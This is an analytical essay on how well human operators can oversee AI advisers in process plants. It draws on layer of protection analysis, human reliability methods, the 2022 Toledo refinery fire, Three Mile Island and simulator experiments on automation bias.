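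The limit is a convention rather than an experimental result. It seems sensible, because it stops companies from claiming better performance than they have proved. But companies easily come to treat the limit as the default value. After Buncefield, HSE had specialists examine 15 real analyses of tank overfilling. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) found that analysts usually took 0.1 for the operator's response from the standard without evidence that it fitted the site. Only one of the 15 analyses tested how much its conclusion depended on its assumptions.

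Many of the 15 also failed to show that their layers were independent. In 11 of them, the two layers were a high-level alarm and a separate, higher alarm, each relying on an operator's response. If the same distracted person had to answer both, the second alarm would reduce the risk by much less than a further factor of ten. Another analysis counted a failure of the tank gauge as a starting event and then took credit for alarms from that gauge, which is the arrangement that failed at Buncefield. If analysts make this mistake with a single gauge, they may easily make it with an AI that draws on hundreds of instruments and feeds several screens.

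### When the AI supplies the operator's picture

In *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (2016), Chambers explains that HSE would not accept a claim of protection from an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm display. HSE would also reject the claim if the operator had other demands on their time, and few control rooms could keep an operator free of those during an upset. Chambers was not discussing AI, but the first objection clearly applies when the same AI runs the process and summarises it for the operator.

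In practice the dependence is often partial. Kosmowski points out that real layers are more or less dependent and that simple multiplication then needs correcting. In the illustrative vessel, let *d* be the share of the AI's dangerous deviations in which it also gives the operator a false picture, and assume that the operator always fails in those cases:

**operator's failure probability = d + (1 − d) × 0.1**

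If the AI misleads the operator in half of the deviations, the operator's failure probability is 0.55. If it does so in only one deviation out of ten, and the operator has good independent information in the other nine, the probability is still 0.19, nearly double the original figure and too high for the response to receive any credit.

A company can keep the operator independent of the AI by giving them information that does not pass through it. The Process Safety Leadership Group accepts that when an automatic tank gauge fails, the operator who normally controls the filling may still count as a layer of protection if a separate high-level alarm alerts them. The same arrangement could work with an AI controller, provided that no AI filters the alarm before it reaches the operator. Even with independent wiring, though, the operator's judgement could still depend on the AI, and the calculation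 would not account for this. An operator who hears the separate alarm might dismiss it because the AI has been right all year and shows a normal level.

In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026), a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues that AI may advise and optimise but should never change shutdown settings or suppress a safety function. The essay presents no data, and two of its points are hard to reconcile. Koelemij describes the person who receives AI advice as the final barrier before the consequences, but also warns that advice can shape how operators understand the plant. Under layer of protection analysis, the more the advice shapes that understanding, the less the person counts as a barrier.

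### Adjusting the number for a real control room

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people fail at a given task under given conditions. One widely used method is SPAR-H, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005. An online summary, *SPAR-H*, says the method starts from an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out a known action. Boring and Blackman of Idaho National Laboratory explain that the analyst then multiplies this probability by factors for eight conditions, most of which make errors more likely when conditions are poor. The NRC adds a step for dependence, since one error can make the next more likely.

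Bridges and colleagues have adapted SPAR-H for process plants. Their ten factors cover the time available, stress, complexity, experience, procedures, displays and tools, fitness for duty, supervision, the work environment and communication. A good condition usually gets a multiplier of 1. High stress doubles the error rate, barely adequate time multiplies it by 10, and a missing or misleading display multiplies it by 20.

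They also adjust for practice. They start from 0.0008, which they consider the lowest possible human error rate, and multiply it by a practice factor. *PPY* is how many times a year the operator practises the response, counting real alarms as well as drills:

**practice factor = (250 ÷ PPY)^0.6 + 0.4 × (PPY ÷ 1000)²**

With one practice a year, the practice factor is about 27.5, which gives a failure probability of 0.022 if all other conditions are good. The paper gives no worked example, but its steps imply multiplying this probability by the other factors. Slight fatigue, which includes working more than eight hours a day, doubles it. The lack of a standard for spoken communication triples it when the response needs coordination. Together, these two factors raise the probability to 0.13. The paper allows no credit above 0.1, so the response no longer counts as a protection layer.

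| Practices a year | All other conditions good | Slight fatigue, no communication standard | The same, with high stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.022 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.087 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.0075 | 0.045 | 0.090 |
| 12 | 0.0049 | 0.030 | 0.059 |

A second practice each year would restore the credit in the middle column, but under high stress the operator would need about six practices a year. Process Improvement Institute estimates that a plant with 20 operators and 130 alarm responses would need about 22 hours per operator to test every response once a year. Testing every response six times would take about 130 hours per operator, although practice on similar alarms counts too, which would reduce the total.

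These figures are useful for seeing which conditions matter most, but I would not put much weight on their exact values.

The paper marks slight fatigue, the lack of a communication standard, and procedures that are at most 75% accurate as normal for the process industry. Such procedures carry a factor of 20. With one practice a year, the three conditions together give 2.6, which is impossible for a probability. The paper also puts the lowest observed failure rate for diagnosing and responding to a critical alarm at about one in ten, "or a little better", but its formula gives 0.022 after a single practice.

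Regulators also have doubts about such methods. An NRC-sponsored study compared several methods' predictions with what crews did in a simulator and found both strengths and weaknesses. According to research for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, companies typically rely on methods that predate computer displays, and these can be poor at estimating the errors people make with computers. Adding an AI adviser takes these methods further from the conditions they were designed for. A newer NRC method, IDHEAS-ECA, models detection, understanding, decision-making, action and teamwork separately, so an analyst using it would at least have to state which of these the AI affects.

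### Ninety-eight drills without a failure

Bridges and colleagues prefer measurement to calculation. They report results, which Process Improvement Institute had already published in 2011, from drills at chemical plants in the United States, Canada and Malaysia, each owned by a different company. In each drill, a supervisor or engineer, usually with little warning, handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing a critical alarm and timed the response. The operator had to work out the right action and carry it out, which often meant going out into the plant.

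The published table covers 12 alarm responses and 98 tests. Every operator succeeded within the time allowed. Average times ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes.

Zero failures in 98 tests supports an upper bound of about 3% on the failure probability, with 95% confidence, because a 3% failure probability would still produce 98 straight successes about 5% of the time. The paper recommends doubling observed error rates to allow for the stress of a real event, which would raise the bound to about 6% (0.06), still comfortably below 0.1.

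This reasoning treats all 98 tests as samples of the same thing. The plants' staff thought that was reasonable because operators performed alike on different alarms. But each response was tested only 5 to 12 times, and for a response with five successes in five tests, the upper bound on the failure probability is 45%. To show a failure probability of no more than 0.1 for one response from its own tests alone, a company would need 29 successes in a row.

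The larger problem is that the drills didn't test whether operators would notice the alarm, or reproduce the stress and confusion of a real upset. The card told the operator which alarm had sounded, but in an alarm flood like the one before the fatal fire at the Toledo refinery in 2022, noticing the right alarm may be the hardest part. Doubling the error rate is only a rough allowance for stress and confusion. The plants' own staff suggested adding surprise to the drills, and using simulators to test detection and diagnosis as well.

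The results are therefore good evidence that trained operators can quickly carry out a known response once they know they need it, but little evidence about overseeing an AI, where the operator may get no warning or a false reassurance. A drill to test such oversight would need a card with wrong advice and a separate instrument that showed the plant's actual state.

The nuclear figures that the consultants cite suggest similar performance. A handbook written for the US regulator estimates that control-room staff have a 90% chance of diagnosing a problem correctly if they have 10 minutes, and 99% if they have 40. Process Improvement Institute notes that these estimates assume no other alarms, yearly practice and several operators in the room, which many chemical plants do not have. It also reports that operators retested every year at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US power company, responded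 correctly within 10 minutes at least 90% of the time.

### Can a person have a failure probability?

Risknowlogy's *Operators and Safety Instrumented Functions (SIF)* (2018) argues against using such a number at all. The consultancy accepts that operators fail, but points out that a bad night, a distraction or a temper can change their performance but not a valve's. It argues that analysts can find and justify almost any figure without making the plant safer. It would rather automate the safeguard or, failing that, give operators good procedures, training and plenty of time.

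Chambers sees a similar difficulty from the regulator's side. Engineers calculate the average failure probability of a simple device by multiplying its rate of hidden failures by half the time between tests. A switch that fails once in 50 years and is tested every year has an average probability of 0.01. Nothing restores an operator the way testing and repair restore a broken switch, and Chambers asks how a company could know that a person still performs as well as the analysts first estimated. He also warns that the search for a number can distract people from preventing the error.

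Bridges and colleagues reply that instruments fail too, and that people can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. Estimating human failure is also useful in practice, because a company that refused to do it would still have to decide whether to install another shutdown system, and might assume without saying so that the operator always succeeds. An average over many people and shifts can inform that decision even if it doesn't describe how a particular operator will perform on a given night.

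The idea fits oversight of AI even less well, because multiplication assumes that improving one layer does not change the others, and operators may check a better AI less, as in the previous section's example. If a new AI caused a fifth as many dangerous deviations but operators missed five times as large a share of them, the number left uncorrected would be the same. An analyst who kept the old figure for the operator would wrongly report a fivefold improvement.

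### Can approving AI advice count as a layer?

When an AI recommends an action and an operator approves it, risk analysts call the approval a cross-check. The Process Safety Leadership Group's guidance is sceptical that a checker will spot an error the first person missed. If both use the same source of information and that source is wrong, the check has no benefit. People are also reluctant to challenge an experienced colleague, and the person being checked may take less care because someone else will look. An operator approving AI advice could easily rely on the same wrong information as the AI or be reluctant to challenge it, and the company's engineers might take less care because the operator will check.

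The guidance allows credit for a check that is independent, effective, required by a formal procedure and recorded. An operator who had to read a separate gauge before approving an action might qualify. But the credit would often belong in the estimate of how frequently wrong actions occur, and would not make the operator a separate layer of protection. If the operator approved a wrong action and an alarm then sounded, the simplest version of the rules would give no credit for the same operator's response to that alarm, since counting both the approval and the response would count one person twice.

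Approval would also have to work very well to count as a tenfold reduction in risk. In the invented example in the previous section, careful operators checked 90% of the AI's recommendations and caught 80% of the errors in those they checked. They therefore missed 28% of all errors, nearly three times the 10% that a tenfold reduction allows. To miss only 10%, they would have to check about 95% of the recommendations and catch about 95% of the errors in them.

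### From 94% to one in a million

Bye compares an AI that answers correctly 94% of the time with nuclear failure rates near one in a million. The AI's 6% error rate is 60,000 times larger, but the two figures measure different things, since the first is a share of answers and the second is how rarely a system may fail. A single safeguard that failed 6% of the time would do slightly better than the 0.1 failure probability that analysts allow an operator. Plants reach very low accident rates by combining several imperfect layers.

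Suppose a plant relies on the AI's advice once a year in a situation where a wrong answer could start an accident, and the AI is wrong 6% of the time. If an independent operator fails one time in ten and the shutdown system fails one time in 100, the accident rate is 0.06 × 0.1 × 0.01 per year, or 60 in a million years. If the plant relies on such advice 100 times a year, the rate is 6 in 1,000 years. Both rates are ten times higher if the operator simply follows the AI. Even at the lowest of these rates, the plant would need another safeguard that cuts the rate by a factor of about 60 to reach one accident in a million years.

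The 94% is also an average, so it may not hold in the situations that matter most. Process Improvement Institute says about half of major accidents in the chemical industry happen during startup, when an AI trained mainly on steady operation would probably perform worst.

Bye thinks that human reliability methods can still handle such systems if they start from the person's role. Bridges and colleagues did not design their table of factors for AI, but it allows a rough estimate. In the table, an obvious diagnosis multiplies the error rate by 0.2, and a misleading display multiplies it by 20. If correct advice made the diagnosis obvious and wrong advice acted like a misleading display, an AI that was right 94% of the time would multiply the operator's average error rate by about 1.4, so the operator would do better without it. On these assumptions, the AI would help only if it was right more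 than about 96% of the time during upsets.

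## Accident investigations: what happens to operators in a plant upset

Accident investigators can use alarm logs, radio recordings and interviews to reconstruct what an operator goes through during an upset. A failure probability of 0.1 conveys little of this. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) covers a fire in Oregon, Ohio, on 20 September 2022 that killed two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey. Neither that fire nor the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island involved AI, but both crews had to work out what their plant was doing from misleading displays.

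### How the Toledo fire developed

The refinery's crude tower separates crude oil by boiling point. Vapour from the top condenses in a drum, where water settles beneath naphtha, a light and very flammable liquid. Normally the naphtha goes to a hydrotreater, which purifies it, and to a gas plant, which uses it to clean gas from other units.

During maintenance that summer, the refinery had replaced the gauge that measured the water in the drum. Water now spilled into the naphtha outlet at a reading of 69%, instead of 100% as with the old gauge, and nobody had told the operators. At about 7:10 p.m. the evening before, an operator partly closed the drum's water valve, and by 11:45 the reading had levelled off at 69%. That would have looked safe to anyone used to the old gauge, but water was already flowing out with the naphtha.

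The water disturbed the units downstream. Soon after 7 a.m. a relief valve near the hydrotreater began opening and closing so violently that it shook the pipes. "I don't know how much longer this pipe can take this," an operator radioed from the scene. At 7:48 the outside operators asked to bypass that section. The refinery coordinator, who ran the control room, agreed at 7:55, but a leak had started at 7:54 and the outside operators could no longer reach the bypass valve. At 8:12 a drain line broke off and released about 29 tonnes of naphtha. The operators sprayed it with water, which probably kept it from igniting.

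They then shut down the hydrotreater and put the gas plant "in bypass", sending gas around it. They also left the plant's gas inlet open, so a path still ran from the plant's main tower, through the bypass line, to the fuel gas drum. That drum mixes gas for the refinery's furnaces and boilers and should contain almost no liquid. The crude tower kept running, but its naphtha could now go only to storage, through a valve too small to handle the flow during an upset.

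The tower was unstable for the rest of the day. Its pressure passed the alarm point at about 10 a.m. and stayed above it for roughly eight hours. It rose far enough to open relief valves at least 11 times. Between 3 and 4 p.m. managers and engineers discussed shutting the unit down or putting it on circulation, in which the same oil goes round without fresh feed. They decided against both. One of them wrote an email summarising the meeting but never sent it, and the Board found no evidence that anyone passed the agreed actions on to the night shift.

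Two operators took over the console that evening, and one had worked there alone for less than a month. At 4:56 one of them began cutting off the light crude oil, about a third of the feed, to reduce the flow of naphtha. Heavy crude automatically replaced it, and the abrupt change upset the tower again. Around 5:40 the level in the naphtha drum jumped from 65% to 89% in less than two minutes. An overflow could have tripped a compressor and shut down another unit, so at 5:41 an operator opened the valve to the idle gas plant to store the naphtha there. The night shift did not know that the day shift had closed the outlet at the bottom of the gas plant's tower.

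At 5:53 two alarms warned of a high level in that tower. At 6:06 an operator shelved them, temporarily removing them from the active list. Three minutes later naphtha began spilling through the bypass line into the fuel gas drum. At 6:16 the control room asked the outside operators to check the drum, and soon told them to drain it as fast as they could. They opened the drains, but naphtha was arriving about twice as fast as the drum's closed drain could remove it, so only stopping the flow at its source would have worked.

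Furnaces began to smoke at 6:20, and at 6:27 the night coordinator ordered the refinery to shut down. By then two of the outside operators had left to check other equipment. The Morrissey brothers, one of them a trainee who had stayed on after the day shift to help, kept draining the drum and opened valves that released naphtha onto the ground. Their colleagues believed the liquid was a water-based solution that had got into the drum before, and the brothers may have too. The vapour ignited at 6:46. At 7:04 an operator realised where the naphtha was coming from and closed the valve to the gas plant, which the control room had opened 83 minutes earlier.

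### 3,712 alarms

A common industry limit is 10 alarms in 10 minutes for one operator. The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, a research group of companies and universities to which BP belonged, considers this about the most a person can analyse and act on. The console controlling the crude tower received 3,712 alarms in just under 12 hours, or one every 12 seconds. The rate was at or above the limit in all but two of the 10-minute periods between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m.

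| Period on 20 September | Alarms | Average per ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 6:50 a.m. to 6:49 p.m. | 3,712 | 52 |
| 5:30 to 6:45 p.m. | 765 | 102 |
| 6:10 to 6:17 p.m., as the fuel gas drum filled | 55 | 69 |
| Night shift's busiest ten minutes before the fire | 281 | 281 |

One person normally ran this console. Even if the two night operators had split the alarms evenly, each would have faced between 12 and 140 every ten minutes. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, which plant owners set up, publishes separate guidance for the period after an upset. It describes 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes as hard to cope with, and warns that operators will very likely abandon the alarm system if there are more than 100.

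The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes was for high flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum, the path the naphtha was taking. At 6:30 the alarm sounded 22 times in one minute, but the Board found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

Engineers can stop an alarm from repeating when a reading hovers around its threshold, for example by adding a short delay. The Board concluded that fuller use of such methods would have made the flood of alarms more manageable, and that the operators could then have stopped the naphtha. The second conclusion is less well supported than the first. The 765 alarms between 5:30 and 6:45 came from 203 sources. If each source had sounded only once, the operators would still have received 27 alarms every ten minutes, nearly three times the alarm-rate limit. Getting below that limit would also have required grouping or suppressing alarms,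 a job that companies now propose to give to AI. A filter that suppressed frequently repeating alarms might have hidden the flow alarm, which the operators needed most.

Averages hide this kind of overload. The console exceeded 10 alarms in one of the 144 ten-minute periods on the day before the fire, and in 99 on the day of the fire. The International Society of Automation's standard recommends that a system spend less than about 1% of its time in alarm flood, measured over at least 30 days. That allows about seven hours a month, which could all fall on one operator's shift. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked the society to add targets for single floods, and the Board's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025 41* (2025) shows that the recommendation was still open in May 2025. A company that used average alarm rates to decide whether its operators had time to oversee an AI could miss the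 same kind of overload.

### The automatic safeguard that the refinery left out

The refinery's hazard studies listed three safeguards against naphtha overflowing from the gas plant, but only one of them, an operator responding to an alarm, could prevent the overflow. Relief valves protected the plant's tower from bursting but could not keep liquid from leaving through a side pipe. Automatic shutdown systems protected the furnaces but could act only after liquid had entered the fuel lines.

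An early design included an automatic control that would close the naphtha valve when the tower's level got too high. In September 2016 a team doing a layer of protection analysis deleted it. According to the project's records, the control was good design but the scenario needed only a relief valve. That may have been true of the accident the team was considering, in which the tower burst. The Board found that the hazard studies before the plant's startup had not considered an overflow into the fuel gas drum. However, the Board's timeline lists a 2015 design document according to which automatic control was unnecessary even though hydrocarbon would flow into the fuel gas system. Someone may therefore have foreseen the route without recognising the danger.

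The operators had sixteen minutes between the tower's high-level alarms and the overflow, and they only had to close one valve from the control room. The consultants cited in the previous section ask for only a little over five minutes for such a response. But they don't count a response as a safeguard if it depends on people noticing their own mistake, and the operators had opened that valve themselves. They wanted the tower to hold naphtha, so they might have taken a high-level alarm as a sign that the plan was working. An automatic control would have closed the valve regardless of what they intended.

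In November 2019, during an earlier upset, operators had opened the same valve, and naphtha had reached the fuel gas drum by the same route, but they cut off the flow before any liquid reached the furnaces. The refinery's investigators recommended ways to prevent a blockage that had contributed to the overflow, but did not recommend an automatic safeguard against the overflow itself. A hazard study of the gas plant three months later did not review the incident, because a different unit's study covered the drum.

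The Board criticised the refinery for relying too heavily on human intervention. In its first recommendation, it asked the new owner, Ohio Refining Company, for engineered safeguards against overfilling that do not depend solely on people. It also recommended a broader policy on abnormal situations, clearer authority to stop work and better control of alarm floods, and asked the American Petroleum Institute for industry guidance on overfilled vessels and fuel gas drums.

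The company has since limited the naphtha valve to 41% open, which allows about a third of its estimated full flow. The fuel gas drum now drains automatically into a closed system. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, the company also measures alarm floods daily, reviews individual cases and has significantly improved the crude console's alarm performance. The Board closed the alarm recommendation in December 2024 but left the one on engineered safeguards open. The company had dealt with the vessels most closely involved in the accident, but the recommendation stayed open because the rest of the refinery's vessels still needed attention, according to the Board's *Status Change Summary ORC (BP Husky R1) O ARAR* (2024).

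### Why nobody stopped the unit earlier

Refinery policy gave every employee the right to stop unsafe work, and some procedures authorised qualified operators to shut down a unit. The outside operators asked for action that morning, and the managers considered a shutdown in the afternoon, but no one ordered one until the night coordinator did. He said that liquid in the furnaces had made it "a very easy decision". One console operator told investigators that the evening's trouble had seemed like a "normal upset" and that he had thought "we can get this".

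At each stage, keeping the unit running avoided a certain loss, such as a tripped compressor or a halted unit, while the danger remained uncertain. To stop the unit, someone would have had to decide under stress, and perhaps against colleagues' wishes, that this upset was unlike the ones they had controlled before. The Board describes stop-work authority as a last resort that is prone to failure.

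According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025 44* (2025), the company wrote a new stop-work procedure with examples and trained its staff in it, which the Board accepted in May 2025. A new procedure for the crude tower, which specifies when operators must shut the tower down or put it on circulation, will probably do more. The Board estimates that those rules would have required operators to do one or the other before noon on the day of the fire, almost seven hours before the vapour ignited.

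Operators who may override an AI at any time, but haven't been told when they must, are in much the same position as the Toledo crew. They have to justify stopping a system that usually works, and if they were right to stop it, there is no accident to show that they were. If a limit were set in advance, such as a pressure at which the AI must hand over control, they would not have to justify the decision.

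### Believing the display

The fuel gas drum at Toledo had two level gauges. One used radar and read correctly for any liquid. The other calculated the level from the liquid's weight, and engineers had calibrated it for the water-based solution that sometimes collected in the drum. Naphtha is lighter, so this gauge stayed at about 67% of its range while the drum overflowed.

A crew that understood the gauges could have inferred from their disagreement that the drum held something lighter than the usual solution, probably a flammable liquid. The gauges had disagreed in the same way in 2019, but the refinery had not taught operators what this meant. It has since added an alarm that sounds when the readings differ by more than 10%. Operators who check an AI against an independent instrument would also need to know what a disagreement means.

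The display became more misleading as the emergency went on. At 6:32 the brothers opened a small valve beside the second gauge, and the gauge's reading dropped to zero. A console operator took this to mean that the drum's level was falling, until an outside operator looked through the sight glass and reported that the level was still high. By then a gas detector near the drum was sounding its horn. A configuration error had disabled the detector's alarm in the control room, but its reading was still available on the console.

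On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened and then stuck, letting cooling water escape from the reactor. An indicator on the control panel showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close, but the crew took it to mean that the valve had closed. More than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak. In the meantime, the crew cut back the emergency cooling water because a reading from another instrument made the system appear too full, and part of the reactor's core melted.

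The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Policy Statement on Nuclear Power* (2026) blames inadequate training and poor displays. No instrument showed the valve's actual position or how much coolant remained, and many alarms were hard to tell apart. The society represents the specialists who work on such problems, so it has an interest in this explanation. Still, even a better-trained crew would have had to infer the valve's position from indirect signs.

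The indicator correctly showed the signal, but the crew mistakenly took it as evidence of the valve's position. Operators could easily make the same mistake with an AI. If the AI reports that it has closed a valve, it may only have sent the command. A display that shows the AI's commands separately from measurements of what the plant did would let operators see the difference.

### What applies to AI, and what doesn't

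The clearest lesson for AI oversight is that operators have the least time to check an AI's advice during an upset, when that advice is likely to be at its worst. The overloaded Toledo crew missed a repeated alarm about the flow they needed to stop, so it would be unwise to assume they could also have compared an AI's diagnosis with independent instruments. A company that relies on such checks has to show that operators can make them during an alarm flood as well as in normal operation.

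The Toledo fire differs in other ways from a plant upset involving AI. The operators had no AI adviser, so the fire provides no evidence about automation bias towards AI advice. One operator recalled that almost everything was in manual control by the end, so they were not the bored monitors that Bainbridge worried about. A miscalibrated gauge also errs in a regular way that engineers can explain to a crew in a sentence, whereas an AI's mistakes may be less regular, and it can offer plausible reasons for them.

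An AI system that traced the naphtha back to the open valve before 6:09 could also have prevented the overflow, but simpler technology might have been enough. After the Texas City explosion, the Board had recommended a display that compares the liquid entering a unit with the liquid leaving it. At Toledo, such a display could have shown naphtha entering the gas plant's tower and nothing leaving by its normal outlet, though an operator would have had to look at it, which the deleted automatic control would not have required.

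### The rescues that nobody counts

Investigators choose accidents because something went badly wrong, so their reports cannot show how often operators fail. Reports on ten upsets that crews failed to control would be the same whether those were the only failures in 100 upsets, a rate of 10%, or in 10,000, a rate of 0.1%.

Operators' successes rarely get much attention. The 2019 overflow led to an internal report only because liquid had reached a drum where it did not belong. On the day of the fire, the crew closed off a relief valve before dawn and sprayed that morning's leak before it could ignite. The Board's account includes these actions because two people died later. A console operator told investigators that in an ordinary week he would report a high level over the radio, watch the reading fall and know that someone outside had helped.

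Hindsight also affects how people read the record. Anyone who knows about the naphtha can pick out the flow alarm at once, but the operators had 202 other sources of alarms to consider and did not know which one mattered. The Board is reasonably cautious in saying that a less overloaded crew "might have" found the source. Elsewhere it says more firmly that the fatal accident would not have happened if the refinery had stabilised the crude unit before the night shift arrived, which is plausible but cannot be tested.

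The official cause of an accident depends on how far back the investigator traces events. The Board named opening valves and removing a flange on the drum as the cause, and listed the missing safeguards, the alarm flood and the failure to shut down as contributing factors. Another investigator could just as reasonably have named the missing automatic control as the cause and treated the draining of the drum as its result. The Board also had to guess what the brothers thought was in the drum, because it could not ask them.

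Researchers have to put many people through the same upset, and record both successes and failures, to learn how often crews recover and whether an AI adviser would make recovery more or less likely.

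## Laboratory experiments with small simulated plants

Researchers can put dozens of people through the same fault on a small simulated plant, a simplified process running on a computer, whereas causing an upset at a real refinery to study its operators would be irresponsible. They usually recruit students, teach them the process for a few hours and make the automation fail at a chosen moment. If they randomly assign people to different versions of the automation, they can be fairly confident that the automation caused any large difference in results.

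### The simulated dairy

Much of what researchers believe about trust in process control began with a simulated milk pasteurization plant. Jieun Lee rebuilt the program and describes it in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). A pump moves raw milk from a vat to a heater. Milk that reaches between 70 and 85°C counts as pasteurized. Cooler milk recirculates, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The operator adjusts the heating and the pump to pasteurize as much milk as possible, and can type in pump settings or switch the pump to automatic.

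In 1996 Muir and Moray reported two experiments with this plant in which they varied how well the pump and its display worked, and asked people how much they trusted it. People based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even a fault that made no difference to the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component also spread to another of its functions, but not to separate components. If operators react to AI in the same way, a harmless error in its alarm filter could make them doubt its diagnoses, especially if they regard the two as one system.

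People used the automation they trusted and took manual control when they distrusted it. They also monitored it less when they trusted it more. This is early evidence for the problem in the invented example where operators checked the AI less as it got better.

John Lee's 1992 thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which Moray supervised, reports four experiments on a version of the dairy with three automatic controllers. The first included temporary and continuous faults. Each fault affected trust over several trials, so trust did not simply drop during a fault and return afterwards. According to Jieun Lee's summary, trust could start to recover while a fault continued, but it did not return to its previous level. People may have learned to work around a fault they had come to expect.

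The second and third experiments examined how people chose between automatic and manual control. John Lee found that trust alone did not explain this choice well enough, so he added people's confidence in their own ability to run the process. Trust, self-confidence and each person's general leaning towards or against automation together accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much people used the controllers. Models of this kind also include recent behaviour, so part of the fit may reflect habit.

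Operators' self-confidence matters for oversight. An operator who doubts a pump controller will probably take over if they feel sure of running the pump by hand, but may leave the controller on if they do not. If operators' manual skills fade, as Bainbridge expected, they could therefore keep relying on automation they no longer trust.

In the fourth experiment, people looked more often at the controllers they distrusted, which agrees with Muir and Moray's result. Neither result shows that the extra attention went to the right place at the right time.

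Muir and Moray's account of how trust develops has held up less well. They found that trust depended first on faith (a belief that the machine would cope with situations it had not yet faced), then on dependability (whether people could rely on the machine as a whole), and finally on predictability (whether it behaved consistently). Jieun Lee repeated the procedure with 12 male students in Japan and found that dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022) regarded this as a failure to replicate the original finding and made further attempts, one of them with engineering students.

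I don't think either account is settled, because an experiment with 12 people has a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it is very strong, about 0.7 or more. The simpler findings are better supported, since Jieun Lee also saw trust grow with use, fall after a fault and recover once the machine worked properly. Her students used automatic control more than Muir and Moray's participants had, which she attributes to how familiar automation has become. The old experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how much people rely on automation today, even if their findings about what makes that reliance rise and fall still hold.

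### Following a wrong diagnosis

In the dairy, people mostly had to decide whether to switch a controller on, but overseeing advisory AI also requires them to notice when specific advice is wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied this at the Berlin Institute of Technology with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule.

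The system controlled the capsule's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. An alarm then sounded, and the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random. They had to click on a tank level, flow rate or graph to see it, and it disappeared after ten seconds, so the researchers could record what each student looked at before accepting a diagnosis.

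Fifty-six engineering students took part, 14 in each of four groups. One group had no help. Another had an aid that diagnosed each fault, and a third had an aid that also listed what to do. The last group's aid carried out the whole response once the student approved it. The researchers warned everyone with an aid that it could be wrong and told them to check it. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

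While the aid was right, nearly all first repair orders were correct, compared with about 91% in the group without an aid. But when it gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed it, while only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. Many of those 18 would probably have diagnosed the fault correctly if the aid had offered no diagnosis.

If, as these figures suggest, students with an aid diagnose nearly every fault correctly when the aid is right and 57% when it is wrong, they will do better on average than students without one as long as the aid is wrong less than about one time in five. This rough calculation treats all faults as equally serious and assumes that people would not check the aid more if it failed often.

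Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading that contradicted it, so skipped checks do not explain most of the mistakes. Across the earlier faults, students had looked at about 93% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it had looked at the numbers without taking them in.

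This puts an upper limit of 69% on *s*, the share of errors that a check catches. If all 24 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had checked it fully, 24 of 35 full checks would have caught the error. If some of the 24 had relied on partial checks, the share would be lower. The readings clearly contradicted the aid, and the students had passed a test on how to interpret them.

The students whose aid carried out the response accepted its diagnoses faster, in about 21 seconds rather than 28. When confirming a diagnosis required them to try a control action as well as read values, they often skipped the action. They were no more likely than the other two groups to follow the wrong diagnosis (the rates across the three groups were 36%, 43% and 50%). With 14 students per group, this is weak evidence that the type of aid makes no difference. A study would need nearly 190 students per group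 to have a good chance of detecting a real difference between the highest and lowest rates.

### Does meeting a failure help more than a warning?

Manzey and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 88 engineering students, who all used the aid that carried out the response itself. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start. It then worked correctly either 5 or 20 times before giving another wrong diagnosis. The table combines the results of both experiments.

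| Situation | Students who got the critical fault wrong |
|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| No aid | 1 of 14 |
| Aid that diagnoses | 6 of 14 |
| Aid that diagnoses and lists actions | 7 of 14 |
| Aid that diagnoses and acts on approval | 5 of 14 |
| *Second experiment* | |
| No earlier failure, 5 correct diagnoses | 6 of 22 |
| No earlier failure, 20 correct diagnoses | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure, then 5 correct diagnoses | 0 of 22 |
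| One earlier failure, then 20 correct diagnoses | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20% of the students who had only received a warning followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had already seen the aid fail. That is a large benefit from one bad experience, but it is less clear that the benefit lasts. When the wrong diagnosis came after five correct ones, six of the students who had only been warned followed it, and none of those who had seen the aid fail did. After 20 correct ones, the numbers were three and two.

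Over the longer session, students who had seen the aid fail early checked 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others, and the gap did not close. Their trust partly recovered as the aid kept working, although it took many correct diagnoses to make up for one failure. So people can regain trust in a system without becoming less careful, and the link between trust and monitoring in the dairy experiments does not always hold.

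To find out why students followed the wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided and asked what they had seen. Of the 11 who made the mistake, six had not checked all the necessary readings. Four had checked them all but could not report them correctly. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which they would have seen if the aid had been right, but the display had shown a much lower one. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

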